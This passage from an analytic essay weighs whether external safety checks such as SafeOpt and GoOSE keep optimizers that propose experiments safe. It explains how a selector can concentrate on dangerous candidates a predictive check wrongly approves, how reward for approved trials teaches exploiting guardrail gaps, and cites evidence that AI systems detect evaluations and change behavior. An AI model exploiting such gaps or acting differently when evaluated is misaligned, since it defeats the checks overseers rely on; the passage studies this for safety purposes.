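People who think outside checks are enough can cite proofs. SafeOpt's safety guarantee holds whichever permitted input the program picks. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, GoOSE has a high probability of running only safe trials, whichever algorithm makes the suggestions.

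The opposing view is that a check based on predictions will wrongly approve some dangerous candidates, and a good selector will tend to pick them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are dangerous and the check wrongly approves two. A random choice among the approved candidates would be dangerous about 0.02 percent of the time. But if heat raises both the yield and the danger, those two may have the highest predicted yields, in which case the selector will pick one of them.

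Stanton and colleagues found that intervals can be unreliable where the optimizer's picks concentrate, even though their selector was an ordinary formula not designed to evade checks. A more capable system might also model the check itself. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behavior, which a network that scores temperatures cannot do.

GoOSE limits the search for gaps by requiring a chain of safe trials between the known settings and each new one. This works because the distance between two temperatures is meaningful, and engineers can estimate how fast pressure changes with temperature. Experiments described in words have no such measure of distance. Changing one reagent in a long protocol can make it deadly while barely changing the text. The proofs therefore support outside checks for today's optimizers, which choose settings within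 limits, but not for a system that proposes open-ended experiments.

The training signal matters for such a system even with a guardrail in place. A selector rewarded for approved trials with high yields would learn to exploit any gap in the guardrail that raised its reward. A network trained only to forecast isn't rewarded for exploiting gaps, but a rule that picks the trials with the highest forecasts can still find them.
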